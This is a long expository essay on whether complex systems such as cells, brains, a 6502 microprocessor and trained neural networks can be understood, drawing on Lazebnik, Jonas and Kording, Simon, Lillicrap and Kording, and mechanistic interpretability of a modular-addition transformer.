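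The law also compares two unequal tasks, because an inventor may use any mechanism that works, while an analyst has to find the one that is really there. The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes from this, in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, that a natural mechanism may be hard to discover without being insuperably complicated. The carts support him, since an observer might write pages about the character of a machine with two wires. This is another reason for caution about von Neumann's remarks on the visual brain.

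### A broken radio

Biologists do examine the parts inside the systems they study, but the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought they would still fail to understand something much simpler than a cell. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) begins with his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet the more facts they collected, the less they seemed to understand. Lazebnik suspected their methods, so he imagined applying them to an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

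His biologists buy many identical working radios. They sort the parts into families by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time or shoot the radios with metal particles to see what breaks. A lucky researcher finds that the music stops without a long, extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. A rival finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, which becomes the Really Important Component. The two objects are evidently aerials for different wavebands. The researchers quarrel until somebody discovers a switch that determines which one the radio needs.

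The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can find and replace a burnt-out part. But a radio may also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, which the biologists can't tell from the parts' appearance or connections. A trained repairman could fix such a radio. Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram follows standard rules, gives quantities such as the capacity of each capacitor, and lets the reader recognise familiar units such as an amplifier. A biologist's diagram typically has the protein that most interests the biologist in the middle, with arrows to everything else.

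Lazebnik expected colleagues to object that cells are too complex for engineering methods. He replied that a method that is inefficient on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. He also argued that "complexity" is a term inversely related to understanding, because the inside of a radio overwhelms a biologist but not an engineer. On this view complexity depends partly on the observer, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which is the same for every observer. He answered the objection that cells are fundamentally different from machines by saying that chemists had once believed urea was fundamentally different too, until one of them made it from inorganic materials.

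His argument has a gap. People designed the radio using the same concepts that the repairman uses, so a part labeled as an amplifier on the diagram does work as an amplifier in the radio. Nobody designed the cell, so we do not know in advance that any compact set of engineering concepts will fit it.

### Neuroscience on a games processor

Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a similar experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor family found in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal, and analysed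 the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses small circuits such as adders to change the numbers held in its registers, which are small storage locations on the chip. The adders consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

The removal experiment disabled the transistors one at a time by holding each in the "on" position, and tested whether a game still drew its first picture.

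| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 transistors that only one game needs are not specialised for that game. The processor does not contain the games' programs, and its transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, for whatever program is running. A transistor can matter to only one game because that game happens to need a certain operation while it starts. A neuroscientist who found 186 cells that an animal needs for only one behaviour would be tempted to conclude that they were specialised for it, which would be like calling a transistor a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The figure of 1,565 is also unreliable as a count of useless parts, since a transistor may be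 unnecessary for the first picture and essential a minute later.

For the tuning analysis, Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. Neuroscientists use this kind of comparison to find cells that respond to features such as the angle of a line. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness, and thought the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

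The connectivity analyses did a little better. An algorithm that groups transistors by their connections picked out some that store a state from one clock tick to the next and others that mostly invert a signal. These groups reflect real structure, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not explain how it computes. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region improves predictions of activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where results build up. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

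Some results resembled recordings from real brains. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated while large groups were strongly coordinated, and average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms. These rhythms are by-products of the computation. A method that reduces all the activity to six patterns recovered the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but someone with only those patterns would not learn what the processor does with what it reads.

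Jonas and Kording raised two kinds of objection to their own experiment. The first is that the methods could be better. If researchers could make the chip repeat a single operation, removing a transistor would show much more clearly what that transistor contributes. Researchers who suspected that the chip contains adders could look for them, and new algorithms might search for parts within parts or compare several processors. The second is that processors differ from brains. A brain is noisy, does far more in parallel, and can often reassign work after damage. A neuron typically has many times more inputs than a transistor, and brain areas may be more specialised than regions of a chip. Jonas and Kording accepted that these differences are a reason for caution, but saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, which are much more complicated and much harder to experiment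 on.

The difference in specialisation is a reasonable objection to the removal result, because a general-purpose processor is designed to keep its behaviours in software and brains did not evolve to do so. But it doesn't undermine the broader result that the usual methods missed the processor's short, well-known explanation, even with complete data and unlimited experiments. So when the same methods fail on a brain, that is weak evidence that the brain has no short explanation.

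### What complete wiring diagrams have and haven't explained

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, was for a long time the only animal with a complete wiring diagram, or connectome. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published it in 1986. Biologists have since traced some of the worm's reflexes, such as backing away from a touch on the head, to small groups of neurons. Jonas and Kording note that disabling a single worm neuron can markedly change what the animal does, so removal experiments are more informative there than on the chip. But the connectome doesn't give the response of each neuron or the effect of each connection, so it is more like a neural network's architecture with most of the weights missing than a full blueprint of the network.

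The fruit fly is now the leading test case. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in nine papers. In September 2026, researchers added the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) of an adult male. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the total as 166,000 neurons, which is higher partly because it includes the nerve cord.

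Researchers have used these maps to make predictions. The Chinese science journalist Xu Yue describes two examples in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use brain maps to predict a virtual fly's movements", 2026). In 2024, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus and colleagues, working with a group in Tübingen, built a neural network with the connections of the fly's visual system. They also had to guess the circuit's function. When they had the network detect moving objects in videos, it predicted the electrical activity of every neuron in that part of the brain, and the predicted patterns agreed with recordings from real flies responding to movement.

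The second model, presented in November 2026 at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting, adds a body. The team digitally reconstructed a fly, linked each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and connected thousands of bristles and other receptors to sensory neurons. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in live flies making similar movements. Switching on those neurons while the digital fly walked straight made it turn. According to Xu, Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped build the connectome, called the approach very promising and looked forward to trying the model once the team releases it.

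Realistic walking alone would have been poor evidence. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body. A separate neural network, trained by trial and error, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and are only distantly related to flies. The trained network had evidently compensated for the wrong brain. They conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour even if it gets the biology wrong.

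After the male fly connectome came out, videos spread of virtual fly brains playing the games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of the ones he could check did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly hardly used its visual input and, according to its maker, had been overtrained on one piece of music.

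McGill's models have passed a harder test by also matching activity inside the animal, which is good evidence that the wiring constrains what the neurons do. The models predict this activity but don't yet explain it. Someone with a perfect simulation of a fly could read every connection and record every neuron, just as someone with a trained network can. The simulation would be useful in practice because, unlike a real fly, which soon dies, it allows fast and repeatable experiments.

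### Simon's watchmakers

Simon gave a general reason to expect living things to be easier to describe than their number of parts suggests. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. If the telephone rings while Tempus is working, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

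If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts undisturbed in about 43 of every million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but about nine in ten attempts at a unit succeed. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

His own assumptions give a figure nearer 2,000. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of steps needed to add n parts in a row without one is:

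(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

This comes to about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per unit, or about 1,170 per watch. Simon's ratio of Tempus's work to Hora's was twice as large because he counted five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them run to the end and take ten. The ratio depends much more on how often the telephone rings. With one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora.

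Simon didn't take the number seriously either. He wanted to show that complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, so most complex things we find in nature should consist of parts within parts. This requires no watchmaker, because combinations that happen to be stable last long enough to become the material for the next stage. The argument doesn't automatically apply to trained neural networks, because ordinary training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't depend on half-finished assemblies staying intact between stages.

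### Why nearly independent parts make descriptions short

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. His example is a well-insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in a few hours but take days to even out between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over the long run, it affects the others only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

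This makes the description much shorter. A thousand parts that all affect one another have 499,500 pairwise interactions. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, and groups affect each other only through their averages, there are 4,500 pairs inside the groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, for a total of 9,450, about a fiftieth as many. The description gets shorter still if many groups are alike, because one can describe a single group and say where the copies go. Simon compressed a square of 64 letters to 35 symbols in this way.

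Herbert Simon also used von Neumann's phrase, but he called a structure its own simplest description only if it is completely without redundancy, meaning that no aspect of it can be inferred from any other. He thought most complex structures in the world are enormously redundant, and that a simple description of them depends on finding the right representation. His view counts against expecting organisms to meet the self-description criterion, but it leaves open how long finding that representation might take. The 6502 microprocessor, for example, is full of repeated, nearly separate units, yet Jonas and Kording's methods did not find its adders.

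### Do cells and brains have this structure?

Anatomy supports Simon's view. Bodies consist of organs, organs of tissues, and tissues of cells, which have compartments of their own. All proteins are made from the same set of about twenty amino acids. A fly's compound eye repeats one small unit hundreds of times, and much of the circuitry behind it repeats as well. McGill's first model predicted activity in the fly's visual system without simulating the rest of the fly, which is some evidence of near-independence in a brain.

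In most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly are close together, so one can find the groups by looking at where things are. Simon himself recognized that nerve cells are a difficult case because, like telephone wires, they allow strong and specific interactions at great distances. Jonas and Kording add that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into areas, and that careful studies keep finding very different responses among cells in the same area. After brain damage, a function can also move to a different part of the brain, which suggests that the boundaries are not fixed.

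The physicist Walter Elsasser and Simon had a similar dispute about cells. Elsasser argued that the fine structure of protein molecules gradually affects a living cell at every level, so one can't average it out as one can with a crystal. Simon answered that the details that control fast processes, such as metabolism, can be separated from those that control slow ones, such as development. Whether they can be separated depends on how strong the interactions are. The biologists' diagrams that Lazebnik complained about, with arrows from one protein to everything else, don't show those strengths, so they can't settle the dispute. Connectomes have the same limitation until researchers measure what the connections do.

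Simon conceded that if some important systems are complex without having parts within parts, we may largely fail to notice or understand them. Biology's successes may therefore come disproportionately from the systems that are easiest to take apart, which is another reason to be careful with the evidence.

Memory is probably the hardest part of a brain to fit into Simon's picture. Lillicrap and Kording, who for this reason want neuroscience to study learning rules, contrast brains with a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable, so a few averages such as temperature describe them well, but each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events going back to the animal's birth. Much of what people know also seems to have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and neither fact follows from the other.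 Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 object categories, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte per category, that comes to 240 billion bits, forty times the capacity of the genome. A brain could store all of this in its connections and still have an orderly large-scale anatomy.

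## Trained networks: a short training recipe and a long result

The comparison between what a genome can specify and what a brain learns began as an argument about artificial networks. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that, because people can understand the code but not the weights, researchers should for now explain how a network learns rather than how the finished network works, and that neuroscientists should do the same with brains.

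### Tic-tac-toe, Go and the world

Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on the claim that people have so far meaningfully understood only things with a compact description. Tic-tac-toe, their easy case, has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. Go has no known compact rules for judging a position, and people have long tried, largely without success, to distil the game into instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording call the rules of good Go play heavy-tailed, meaning that someone who has learned any small number of them still has a lot to gain from the rest.

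They put the difference down partly to the number of possible games. Go has more than 10^(10^48), and even if we count only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, there are 10^1600. Ruling out half of these would hardly help, because it takes more than 5,000 halvings to get down to a single game. (Their own formula for one halving is a slip. It halves the exponent, which would be an enormous reduction.)

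But a game with a huge number of positions can have a short rule. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Three heaps of a million counters allow about 10^18 positions. Perfect play needs only one rule, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leaves an even number of 1s in every column. The rule is based on parity again, and people could play Nim for years without suspecting it.

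Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a capable network comes from the world, which doesn't compress. Some parts of the world are simple. For instance, scientists have good models of the reflex that keeps a person's eyes steady when the head turns. But recognising images takes a great many unrelated facts, and Lillicrap and Kording think communicating a working model of it is presumably hopeless. They expect a system with many abilities, such as a person who can both recognise objects and play Go, to be even harder to compress.

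Go doesn't fit this step well. A program that learns by playing against itself is given only the rules, so its training recipe is a short description of its weights, though very slow to run. Image recognition may need a long description because it draws on many facts, whereas Go seems to need one only if the description must also be quick to use. Lillicrap and Kording treat the two as the same kind of difficulty, but Kolmogorov complexity is high only in the first case.

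### How small a network can get

Their compression figures date from 2019, when networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters. One of the networks they cite, SqueezeNet, matches the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet with a fiftieth of the parameters and takes up less than half a megabyte, according to *A Transfer Learning Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2026).

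More recent networks are much smaller, though they were tested on easier images. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network with 80,608 parameters, based on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. It correctly classifies 99.34 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, compared with 99.22 per cent for a standard network with 11.2 million parameters, also trained from scratch. In *Quantization Effects of Artificial Neural Networks for Embedded Edge-Computing Applications* (2025), networks with only 1,013 one-bit parameters, which fit into 127 bytes, get more than 70 per cent right.

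*Kilobyte Models* (Dhayalkar, 2026) stores a network as a random seed and a short list of numbers. The seed generates the starting weights and a few thousand fixed random directions. Moving along any one direction changes all the weights at once, and training only has to find how far to move in each. With 4,096 directions and 4 bits for each distance, the list takes 2,048 bytes, and the seed and a scaling factor take another 12.

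| Images | Ordinary network, 105,866 weights | Stored in 2,060 bytes | Stored in 524 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.99% | 98.60% | 96.41% |
| Items of clothing | 91.06% | 89.11% | 85.40% |

At 32 bits per weight, the ordinary network takes up about 420,000 bytes. The version in the middle column is some 200 times shorter, roughly a page of text, not counting the fixed program that regenerates the weights. But it is even harder to read than the weights, because each number in it affects all 105,866 weights in a random pattern. Lillicrap and Kording had already said that compressed networks were not understandable to people in any meaningful sense, and this one is an extreme example. It is also a different network that does the same task slightly less well, so its length puts no limit on the complexity of the original network's behaviour.

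### Writing a network by hand

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a better short description may be possible in an intermediate language, between the training code and the weights, in which people could say how a network works. Their test of such a language is whether a programmer could use it to write a powerful network for image recognition or Go directly, without training it. The hand-made parity network passes this test for its own small task.

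For transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, one candidate is a family of programming languages called RASP. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a transformer can carry out each RASP instruction, so a compiler can turn a RASP program into weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs. They then intervened on the parts of each program to find a small subprogram that was enough to do the task. When a transformer had learned a method that also worked on longer inputs, they often recovered a simple, readable program. The tasks were algorithms and artificial grammars, which are very different from tasks like telling cats from dogs.

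AI agents have recently begun to write weights. An agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a transformer with five parameters that adds two ten-digit numbers. The work took eight minutes and cost $1.05, and the transformer got all 10,010 test sums right. Besides the five parameters, the architecture includes a specially chosen signal for the position of each digit and a gate for carrying. The agent in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) writes new capabilities into the weights of existing language models.

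*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to general question answering. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote a separate network for each task without training any of them. The first three columns below give the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would get 25%. The last column gives a score out of 100 for finding answers in a passage.

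| Network | ARC (science) | MMLU (many subjects) | MathBench (mathematics) | SQuAD (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude, average of two | 50.7 | 31.0 | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| SmolLM2, trained, 135 million parameters | 25.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3, trained, 596 million parameters | 75.4 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 82.5 |

These results would have been hard to imagine in 2019, and they make it risky to assume that only training can produce such abilities. But they are weak evidence that anybody understands trained networks, because the writer was itself a trained network, and the networks it wrote perform much worse than a small trained model that is not specialised for one task. Even a perfect score would not show that we understand trained networks, since someone who can write a network that recognises cats may still not know how a particular trained network recognises them.

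The test is also very demanding, since a doctor can understand a heart without being able to make one. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had proposed a milder standard, borrowed from the physicist Richard Feynman, under which someone understands a network if they can say something about its behaviour without simulating it in detail.

### Temperature and pressure for a network

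Physicists meet that milder standard for gases with temperature and pressure, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording object that brain cells, unlike atoms, are not interchangeable. They also argue that no compact summary could do what a brain does in a world that can't itself be described compactly.

This seems right, but it requires more than the analogy with a gas offers. Temperature and pressure don't let anyone reconstruct the gas either. They answer only some questions about it, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model of, say, eye movements could be useful in the same way.

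Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, found a case in which the analogy holds exactly for one question and mostly fails for another. They trained a network with one input, 240 middle neurons and 720 parameters to give the right output for three input values. Each neuron is either active or inactive for each value, and the neurons fell into three groups according to which values activated them. The researchers replaced each group with five averages, such as the average product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. These 15 numbers predicted the network's three outputs throughout a short training run, with errors of about 10^−13. As with atoms, the details of individual neurons didn't matter, as long as no neuron switched between active and inactive.

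We can't conclude anything definite about other inputs from the 15 averages. The graph of this network's output is a line with one bend for each neuron, and describing each bend takes two numbers, its position and its sharpness. Wang and colleagues prove that when all the bends are in different places, any exact and smooth summary of the whole graph needs at least 480 numbers, two thirds of the original 720. An approximate summary might need far fewer.

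Some laws of this kind also hold for large networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the example of scaling laws, which describe how a network's average error falls along a simple curve as its size, training data and training computation increase. They admit that nobody can yet predict the steepness of these curves from first principles in realistic cases. Average error, like the pressure of a gas, also combines many small events, so a user can't tell from it which questions the network will get wrong.

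### What the recipe does not say

In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a direct reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) argue that understanding a network's code doesn't amount to understanding the network, just as nobody understands the brain by describing it with physics. They also question whether compactness makes code understandable. If a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better than the weights. A programmer who finds a mistake in ordinary code can trace its effects at every level, but an engineer who makes a mistake in a network's architecture often can't say what it will do or even why it is a mistake.

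The second point is good, and it fits the kilobyte networks, which are compact but unreadable. On the first, Lillicrap and Kording recommend the recipe because it is more useful than the weights, and they don't claim that it explains how the network recognises a cat. Someone with only the weights can do little except run the network on its original task, while someone with the recipe can vary it and build networks for other tasks. This is a good reason for an engineer to study the recipe, but the recipe is less help to an inspector who wants to know what one finished network will do.

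The same recipe also produces different networks when the random seed changes. *Quantization Effects* reports that accuracy varied when each of five very small digit classifiers was trained repeatedly. But Simon and colleagues cite many findings that networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, learn to represent their inputs in similar ways. Two image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. However, how similar two networks seem depends heavily on how similarity is measured, and nobody knows how widely the pattern holds.

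### Which details matter

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) proposes a way to decide how much of a model one has to know. It defines a model's epistemic complexity as the length of the shortest statement, in any language, of all the assumptions needed to derive the model's results, and interpretability as the inverse of that complexity. Stating the assumptions of a typical scientific theory takes somewhere between 100 and 10,000 characters, including the background science it relies on.

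Scorzato requires that the assumptions connect to quantities people can measure. Without this requirement, someone could define a quantity called "p-cat", meaning how strongly the network classifies an image as a cat, and then describe the whole network in a few words by saying that the answer is "cat" when p-cat is high. P-cat fails the requirement because a change to an image too small for anyone to see can turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog".

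Physicists understand the results of simulations with millions of operations because a few equations determine those results, so Scorzato doesn't require anyone to follow the steps of a calculation. Physicists can also ignore details such as the random seed because they know these make no difference. Researchers have found no simple rules that guarantee the same for deep networks, so Scorzato counts the full set of starting weights as assumptions. The first version of the paper left out the training data, but the revised version allows the data to count as well if that gives a shorter statement.

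The starting weights are a poor reason to call a network complex, since the definition is based on the shortest statement and a computer generates the weights from a seed of perhaps 64 bits. A Go program trained by self-play would then be highly interpretable, because the measure, like Kolmogorov complexity, does not include the work of getting from the assumptions to the results.

Scorzato's question of which details matter is more useful than the measure. If every run of a recipe produces a network with a certain property, the recipe can explain that property without anyone looking at the weights. Explaining a property that varies from run to run requires examining the particular network. Lillicrap and Kording's advice is therefore good for the properties that runs have in common, provided that researchers can predict those properties from the recipe.

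### Learning opacity

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers mostly can't explain how a network's training unfolds. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns a trained network uses, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights change during training and why training behaves as it does. Even people who design a network and can record every training step may face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl trace it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

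One is sensitivity to the starting point. Their example from nature is a formula for population growth, in which each generation's size is 4x(1 − x), where x is the size of the previous one. Starting from 0.51, the tenth generation is about 0.530, but starting from 0.52 it is about 0.996. For networks, they say the rule for choosing the random starting weights matters more than the exact values. They cite a 2010 experiment in which two rules that differed only in the range of the weights led to test errors up to 12 percentage points apart, and a 2015 experiment in which a network learned under one rule but not at all under another. As a loose comparison, the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017, though 12 points may mean much more on one task than on another.

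Training also involves feedback, because the change in each weight depends on all the other weights and affects how they change next. Wang and colleagues give a small example, a network whose output is the product of two weights, a and w. Suppose the target is 2. The network outputs 1 if both weights are 1, and also if a is 2 and w is 0.5. In a training step with a learning rate of 0.1, each weight grows by 0.1 times the shortfall times the other weight.

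| Start (a, w) | Output before | After one step (a, w) | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 2, 0.5 | 1 | 2.05, 0.7 | 1.435 |

The two networks behave identically but learn at different speeds. When a network has millions of weights, researchers can rarely find a usable formula for the whole process, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl list the risks, including poorly defined concepts and experiments biased towards the result the researchers hope for. Some published findings have failed to replicate.

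The third feature is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In one experiment, a network's final accuracy depended on whether it saw squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes, and for how long. In another, an invisible alteration to a single training image changed the trained network's answers for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl use this case to argue that experts can't foresee the effects of training data by looking at the data. That is true, but somebody might be able to foresee them by calculation. They also say that nobody seems to have tested whether explanations of training still hold when the data change.

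Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, since removing these three features would change how networks learn. This doesn't follow from the features alone. The weather has feedback and is extremely sensitive to its starting point, but meteorologists understand a great deal about it. People who study networks also have an advantage over meteorologists because they know the exact rule by which the system changes and can repeat any run, as Stein and Raidl acknowledge.

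Theory has already replaced some of the guesswork. Simon and colleagues note that the standard rule of scaling a layer's starting weights in inverse proportion to the square root of its width follows easily from basic statistics. A newer theory lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. In basic training without random sampling, the steepest curvature of the error surface typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stays there, and researchers can now largely explain why it stops rising. Simon and colleagues still describe the understanding of deep learning as primitive and say that engineers find most training methods by trial and error. Learning opacity therefore exists today, but there is little evidence that it is permanent.

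### What "100 lines of code" leaves out

A hundred lines of code, at 80 characters a line, come to about 64,000 bits. The code is this short because it calls large software libraries and refers to the training data without containing them. AlexNet shows how much length the data would add.

| Item | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| 100 lines of code | 64,000 |
| AlexNet's 60 million weights, at 32 bits each | 1.9 billion |
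| ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs | 1 trillion |

The weights are about 30,000 times as long as the code, and the photographs are about 500 times as long as the weights. When a network is trained on data, the full recipe includes that data, so it is much longer than the result. Lillicrap and Kording recognise that papers only point to the data, and that a person who looked through all the images would not meaningfully understand them as a whole. Their proposal therefore replaces the weights, which nobody understands, with a short program and an even longer set of photographs. The advantage is that people can at least see what each photograph shows.

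The 100 lines also leave out the computation, which for AlexNet took two graphics processors five to six days, and all the recipes that didn't work. The agent in *Infinity Machine*, for example, searched for a better recipe for a small language model, and tested each candidate by training a new model on a billion tokens, or pieces of text. After two sessions, and after a human operator changed the kinds of idea it tried, it had closed 24 per cent of the gap to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with six times as many parameters.

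Trained networks are easier to build than to understand if we measure building by the effort of a person who already has a working recipe, the data and the computers, but not if we measure it by the length of the full recipe or the total work of discovering it. That person can produce a new image classifier with an afternoon's work and some waiting, whereas nobody has yet completely explained a network like AlexNet. This is a better case for the build-versus-understand criterion than breeding flies, because each training run makes a new network instead of copying an old one. But it compares today's recipes with today's methods of explanation. For parity, understanding is already easier than building, and a good enough intermediate language could make the same true of image classifiers without changing their weights.

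## How long a complete explanation of a small network is

Researchers who want to explain a trained network completely have turned to networks small enough to test on every input. The best-known of these adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, a small transformer with about 227,000 weights and biases, on only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For thousands of passes through these examples, the network got them right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes it got nearly all the other pairs right too, so it must have learned a rule.

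### Addition on five dials

Nanda and colleagues found the rule in the weights. Picture a dial with 113 marks, on which 60 is a turn of 191.2 degrees and 70 is a turn of 223.0 degrees. One turn after the other makes 414.2 degrees, which is 54.2 degrees past a full circle, exactly where the mark for 17 is. The network represents each turn by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines two turns using formulas from school trigonometry:

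cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The cosine is 1 if they coincide and less than 1 otherwise.

With only this dial, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as 17. The network instead uses five dials, on which adding 1 moves the pointer by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. On the dial with step k, the score of answer c to the sum a + b is

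cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

and the network adds up the scores from all five. The table gives some scores for 60 + 70 if every dial counts equally. (In the trained network, the last two count about one and a half times as much as the others.)

| Dial | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
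| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

On dial 14 alone, 25 scores almost the same as the right answer, 17, but dials 35 and 52 rule it out. No wrong answer scores higher than 33, which gets about half the score of 17. The method fits in a few lines of code, while the weights take up more than 7 million bits.

### How well the account fits

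Several tests supported this account. The weights that encode the input numbers contain waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond almost entirely at a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 with formulas, the network's average error rose by only 3 per cent and its answers stayed just as accurate. The error became much larger when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five.

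That last result is good evidence that the five dials produce the network's answers. It also means that the formula simplifies the network, which contains something extra that makes it slightly worse. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. An explanation of which answer the network gives can leave out the other 5 per cent, but an exact account of the scores would have to include it.

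Nanda and colleagues' explanation also left out a step. It described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how they multiply a sine by a cosine, and a neuron that adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero has no obvious way to do this. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that a network can avoid the multiplication by taking the point halfway between the two positions on the dial, which lies in the direction of their average angle, and doubling that angle. They named this method "pizza" and the earlier one "clock". According to a summary of their paper from IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, other networks trained on the same task use more complicated procedures.

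Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons double the angle in networks that add modulo 59. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which is the number the network has to compute. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent. The pizza method has a weakness when two positions are opposite each other, because the point halfway between them is the centre of the dial, which has no direction. They found that this network handles those cases because its neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron had the matching frequencies that this explanation requires.

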